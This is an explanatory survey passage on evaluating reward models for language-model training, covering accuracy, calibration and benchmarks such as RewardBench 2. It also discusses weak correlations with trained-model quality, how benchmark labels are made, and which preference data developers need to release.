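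A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but turns a predicted 70% preference into 99.98%. Raj improved the Bradley-Terry loss with a correction that could not change accuracy, because it kept each rater's ordering. Calibration is not enough by itself either, because if the responses appear in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify the better response. The squared error against held-out choices penalizes both poor calibration and predictions that fail to separate the pairs.

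Padmakumar and colleagues measured how far a reward model's predictions were from the estimated share of people who would prefer each response, a gap that accuracy alone would not show. The average gap was 26 percentage points for questions with several correct answers and 16 for questions with one. Training with larger margins for clearer preferences reduced the first gap to 23 points and left the second almost unchanged.

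### Does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

Pair accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, so developers often use it to choose a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained language model. More recent results depend on how developers use the reward.

A reward model's accuracy is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 reward models each choose from the same 16 responses per prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

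In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified some poor ones but could not rank the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results when they and the language model in training started from different models, even two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe within their own setup instead of using the model itself.

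One reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose again that a reward model greatly overrates a feature found in 2% of responses. About 4% of random pairs contain exactly one response with that feature, and the model will be wrong on perhaps half of these. The flaw therefore lowers accuracy by only about two points, but training can make the feature common. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that the spread of the rewards matters. A reward model can rank all responses correctly but give them such similar scores that the language model learns little.

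Lai and colleagues give a striking example with two language models, each used as the judge to train the same smaller model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices with a poor explanation (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Quality of the trained model | Kept improving | Collapsed |

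Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained model's performance (0.22 to 0.38). Counting a choice as correct only when the explanation was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This resembles the advice that area chairs consider the content of reviews and not only their scores.

The comparison covered only a handful of judges, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged from about 73% to 76%, so accuracy was unlikely to predict anything. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' explanations matched them. The much higher correlation is promising, but it needs testing with more judges and with explanations written by people.

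Reward models for individual users show a similar gap. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to guide a language model's choice of each word, then checked whether the combined system scored a user's preferred response higher than the rejected one. On a dataset of summaries, one method's reward model was 83% accurate and the combined system 81%. Another method's reward model was 77% accurate, but the combined system was only 50–55% accurate, worse than the language model alone. The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the combined system's accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31.

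In another test by Rezk and colleagues, the system wrote titles for researchers' abstracts. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost equal quality, measured by similarity to the researcher's own title. This is a crude measure, since a good title can use different words. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, showing the model examples of the user's preferences worked better than using any of the reward models.

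A benchmark that resembles the intended use may predict results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results, while their accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

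Ma and colleagues also report that their personalized benchmark predicts results better than earlier benchmarks, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for picking the best of 16 responses and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. They compared only six reward models, so a rank correlation below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each model's accuracy, not for the correlation.

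Several of these correlations are imprecise for the same reason, but the studies of reinforcement learning support similar conclusions. Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the good ones, a developer should train a small language model with each and have held-out raters compare the responses.

### How benchmarks make and check their labels

Some benchmarks avoid the noise ceiling by using questions with right and wrong answers. Malik and colleagues chose this approach for RewardBench 2 because human preferences are subjective. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Outside the "ties" category, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

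| Category | Prompts | How the labels were made | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate | Spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tested whether the response followed the instruction | Every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers | Every item |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics | Every item |
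| Focus | 495 | Responses to a slightly altered prompt counted as wrong | The method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote questions with several right answers, with help from AI | Manual check |

The factuality labels are the most vulnerable to shared bias, since language models often make the same mistakes. The focus labels depend on the altered prompts always producing worse responses. The ties category, unlike ordinary pair accuracy, tests whether a reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should score about equally, and both should score well above a wrong answer.

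Labels like these allow scores close to 100%, but mostly can't show whether a reward model predicts what people prefer when several answers are acceptable. Benchmarks of human preferences can test this, but the highest score a model could reach on them is unknown without repeated labels.

Ma and colleagues had people check every response in their benchmark, but they divided the responses among five annotators, so we can't tell from the initial ratings how often two people would agree. They had 156 pairs revised in a first round and 26 in a second, and then a final checker approved everything. This probably improved the labels, but we still can't estimate how many a second checker would have rejected.

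### What a dataset has to release

Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Even when developers publish their data, most of the tests described here would require them to release four things besides a single winner per pair.

| Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A stable code for each rater | Holding out whole raters, estimating their habits and finding shared minority views |
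| Each rater's own label, from before any discussion | Measuring agreement, estimating the ceiling and testing predicted preference rates |
| The order in which the responses appeared | Detecting a preference for the first or second position |
| The time of each label | Finding changes in a rater's standards, and fitting a correction on earlier labels to test it on later ones |

Existing datasets often have repeated labels or identified raters, but not both. PRISM has only identified raters, and HelpSteer2 has only repeated labels. MultiPref has several labels and annotator codes, so it is a good dataset for trying the held-out-rater method. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also uses HelpSteer3 as a source of repeated labels.

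A developer can collect repeated labels for a random sample instead of the whole dataset. One thousand pairs with five labels each would be enough to distinguish the two cases in the earlier table, where all five raters agree on 36% or 44% of pairs. The sample should include close calls, because dropping them raises the ceiling and makes the reward model look better than it will be in use.

Privacy is an obstacle to reanalysis. The policy for the ICML 2023 experiment was to delete all its data by the end of 2024, which protects the authors but prevents anyone from later repeating the analysis with shuffled rankings. Replacing annotators' names and demographic details with random codes would reduce the risk to them, but someone might still recognize a person with unusual opinions from hundreds of labels.
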